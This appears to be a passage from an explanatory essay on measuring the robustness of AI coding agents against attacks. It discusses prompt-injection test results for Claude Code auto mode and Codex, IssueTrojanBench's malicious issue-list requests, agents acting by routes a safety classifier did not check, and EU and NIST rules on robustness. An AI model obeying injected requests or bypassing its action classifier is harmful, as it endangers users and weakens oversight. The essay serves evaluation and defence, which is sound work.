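The middle row uses a standard approximation, 720 / (1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The results don't provide an estimate of ρ, because every run had the same outcome. If an attack either always works on a model or never does, the last row is the right one. Even 4.1% could be too low if some scenarios are close variants of each other. Testing three models doesn't solve this problem, because the tests used the same 72 scenarios for all of them.

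The attacks were also static. Trajectory Labs had tuned them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the reported results. The limits therefore apply to attacks carried over from another model, and an attacker who works on auto mode directly may do better. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a targeted attack, published on August 26, 2026, succeeded in 10 of 15 runs. The two results are consistent because a limit for one mix of attacks doesn't apply to a different attack.

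The test also can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Even with no permission checks, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 runs. If auto mode had no effect, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both successes fell in the group without it. The same attacks were more informative about GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running in the coding agent Codex. They succeeded in 19.03% of runs when it had full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. The higher success rate makes an effect much easier to detect, although OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

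Anthropic warns that the result does not measure a complete product. Trajectory Labs connected the agents to a browser through its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. A deployed system may therefore be safer than the tested one in some respects, but it may also face attacks that the test did not include.

### When "not significant" means "no effect"

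Suppose attacks succeed in 12 of 20 runs against unprotected robots and in 8 of 20 against protected ones. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 50-point improvement to a 10-point deterioration. The result is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the measure has no effect, and it might even prevent most attacks.

Missing evidence doesn't show that a measure has no effect, though one can argue that a large effect would probably have been visible. It may still be sensible for a buyer to treat the measure as useless until someone shows otherwise. To show that the effect is negligible, researchers have to decide beforehand how small an effect would count as negligible, and then show that the whole interval lies within that range. If they choose 5 percentage points and attacks succeed about 60% of the time, they need roughly 740 independent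 runs per group, even if both groups get identical results.

For auto mode, part of the inference is sound. Two successful attacks in 2,160 runs without checks put the true success rate below about 0.33%, if all the runs are independent. Auto mode can't prevent more attacks than would have succeeded without it, so it could have lowered the success rate of these particular attacks by at most about a third of a percentage point. It could still have a large effect on attacks that often work against an unprotected agent.

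### Fewer violations from an agent that does less

A protected agent may break fewer rules because it does less work, as with the constrained drones that hardly moved. For example, an unprotected robot under attack might complete 100 deliveries in a day and enter the forbidden corridor 10 times, while a protected robot completes 20 deliveries and enters it 4 times. The protected robot commits 60% fewer violations, but its violation rate per delivery is 20% rather than 10%. If the hospital later needs 100 deliveries from the protected robot and the rate stays the same, the robot will enter the corridor 20 times.

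The surgeons may reasonably reply that they care about the number of intrusions, whatever the reason. Having the agent do less is a legitimate way to reduce harm. Counting violations is enough if the question is how much harm occurs at the present level of use and the hospital accepts the lost work. To conclude that the agent resists attacks better, researchers need to compare groups that do similar amounts of work or count violations per opportunity.

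Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. This makes it less likely that auto mode sessions contained less harm only because the agent did less work. But people who choose auto mode may already be heavier users, and the number of pull requests is only a rough measure of work.

### From one environment to another

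Other tests of coding agents had very different results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of an earlier version of auto mode in 128 scenarios with no attacker, where it was unclear what the user had authorised. The classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) covers another kind of attack, in which someone adds a malicious request to the list of issues that developers want fixed. Across Claude Code, Codex Desktop and Cursor, 66.5% of these requests got past every guardrail.

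These figures don't contradict the result of 0.00%, because the versions, tasks and definitions of failure differ. But 0.00% would have been a badly wrong estimate for ambiguous instructions or issue lists. A good result may also depend on the model used. In Singh and colleagues' test, all the refusals came from the language models and none from the defences in the surrounding software, so a customer who connected the same software to a weaker model could lose most of the protection.

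Nobody can test an agent in every setting, so researchers have to generalise to some extent. Doing so is reasonable when they know why a measure works and can check that the same reason applies in the new setting. For example, a shield's proof also holds in a second hospital if that hospital meets the conditions the proof depends on.

Another option is to test a measure in randomly chosen hospitals. If it meets its target in all 10 hospitals sampled, the formula for zero failures gives an upper limit of 26% on the share of hospitals where it would miss the target. Repeating the test 1,000 times in one hospital gives no such limit for the others.

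### Closing one route

Suppose a printed pattern sends the robot into the corridor 60% of the time and a false radio signal does so 50% of the time. A new camera filter makes the pattern useless. In a test that uses only the pattern, the attacker's success rate drops from 60% to 0%, but an attacker who switches to the radio signal still succeeds half the time. If the attacker can try both and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success falls from 80% to 50%.

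Agents can also take a route that a safeguard does not cover when there is no attacker. In the test of ambiguous instructions, more than a third of the actions that changed something went by a route that the classifier did not check, according to BestHub. A count of blocked commands would not have included these actions.

Defenders of such measures can point out that closing the easiest route makes attacks harder and may deter people who would not try a more difficult one. That argument is strong when the remaining routes are much harder, or when every route leads through the same point. For example, a lock on the corridor door stops the robot whether a pattern or a radio signal sent it there. A researcher can test the conclusion directly by letting the attacker choose any route and measuring the total harm.

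Anthropic's work with the safety company Apollo Research came closer to this. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic improved the classifier against those that had succeeded. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But the second set was fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the improved classifier.

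### What Article 15 requires

Laws and standards also use the word "robustness", but not always to mean resistance to attack. The AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples.

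Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to publish a figure for its performance under attack. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define its three main terms.

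These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. It gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. For machinery, which may include the hospital's robot, the Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules instead, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

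The relevant draft standard is *prEN 18282*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It has been open to comments from national standards bodies since May 2026, and publication is planned for January 12, 2027. The draft has sections on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-teaming and acceptance criteria. It does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, and developers may use alternatives to techniques that are not reasonably attainable if they justify this in their documentation. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, products that comply with it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

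The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one, which is narrower than the threat models that researchers use. The simulated robot that won by lying on the ground would hardly fit this definition, although the draft's broader term "model evasion" might cover it.

For the hospital robot, convincing evidence would probably include a written threat model, tests with attackers who adapt to the finished system, a maximum acceptable violation rate set before testing, and a plan for responding to new attacks. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide from a German research institute, similarly lists documented stress and security tests, and says that whether they are thorough enough depends on context. None of this requires proof that every permitted attack fails. It also doesn't require an unprotected group for comparison, because the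 law regulates the level of security a system reaches. A supplier could therefore comply without knowing which of its measures works.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST's guidance in this area imposes no legal duties. According to NIST, the March 2025 edition of its taxonomy covers attacks on all the main learning methods, including reinforcement learning. NIST released a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), on November 9, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft classifies attacks by learning method, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST's bulletin, it concentrates on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them.

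A developer can use a taxonomy to describe a test precisely, though the taxonomy sets no standard to pass or fail. For the commissioned test of auto mode, the description would state that the attacker controlled material the agent read, that the attacks came from work on an older model, and that the attacker could not revise them after seeing auto mode's responses. Readers could then see which attackers the 0.00% does not cover. Two developers could describe their tests in the same terms and still choose attacks of very different strength, so a shared vocabulary doesn't make their success rates comparable.

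### Measuring the effect of a legal duty

Article 15 does not apply yet, so nobody has been able to measure how applying it changes robustness. Developers may already be preparing for it, but any improvement before the deadline could also come from better models, customer demand or experience of attacks.

Because the duties start on different dates for the two groups, researchers could test a sample of systems from each group before December 2027 and test the same systems again just before the second group's duties begin in August 2028. If attack success fell from 40% to 25% in the group already under the duty and from 38% to 33% in the other, the estimated effect of the duty would be the difference between the two declines, a reduction of 10 percentage points.

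That estimate assumes the two groups would otherwise have improved equally, which is doubtful if one consists mostly of software and the other of physical products. If the second group prepared early, the effect would look smaller than it is. The researchers would also have to tune new attacks in each round, since developers could have blocked the old ones.
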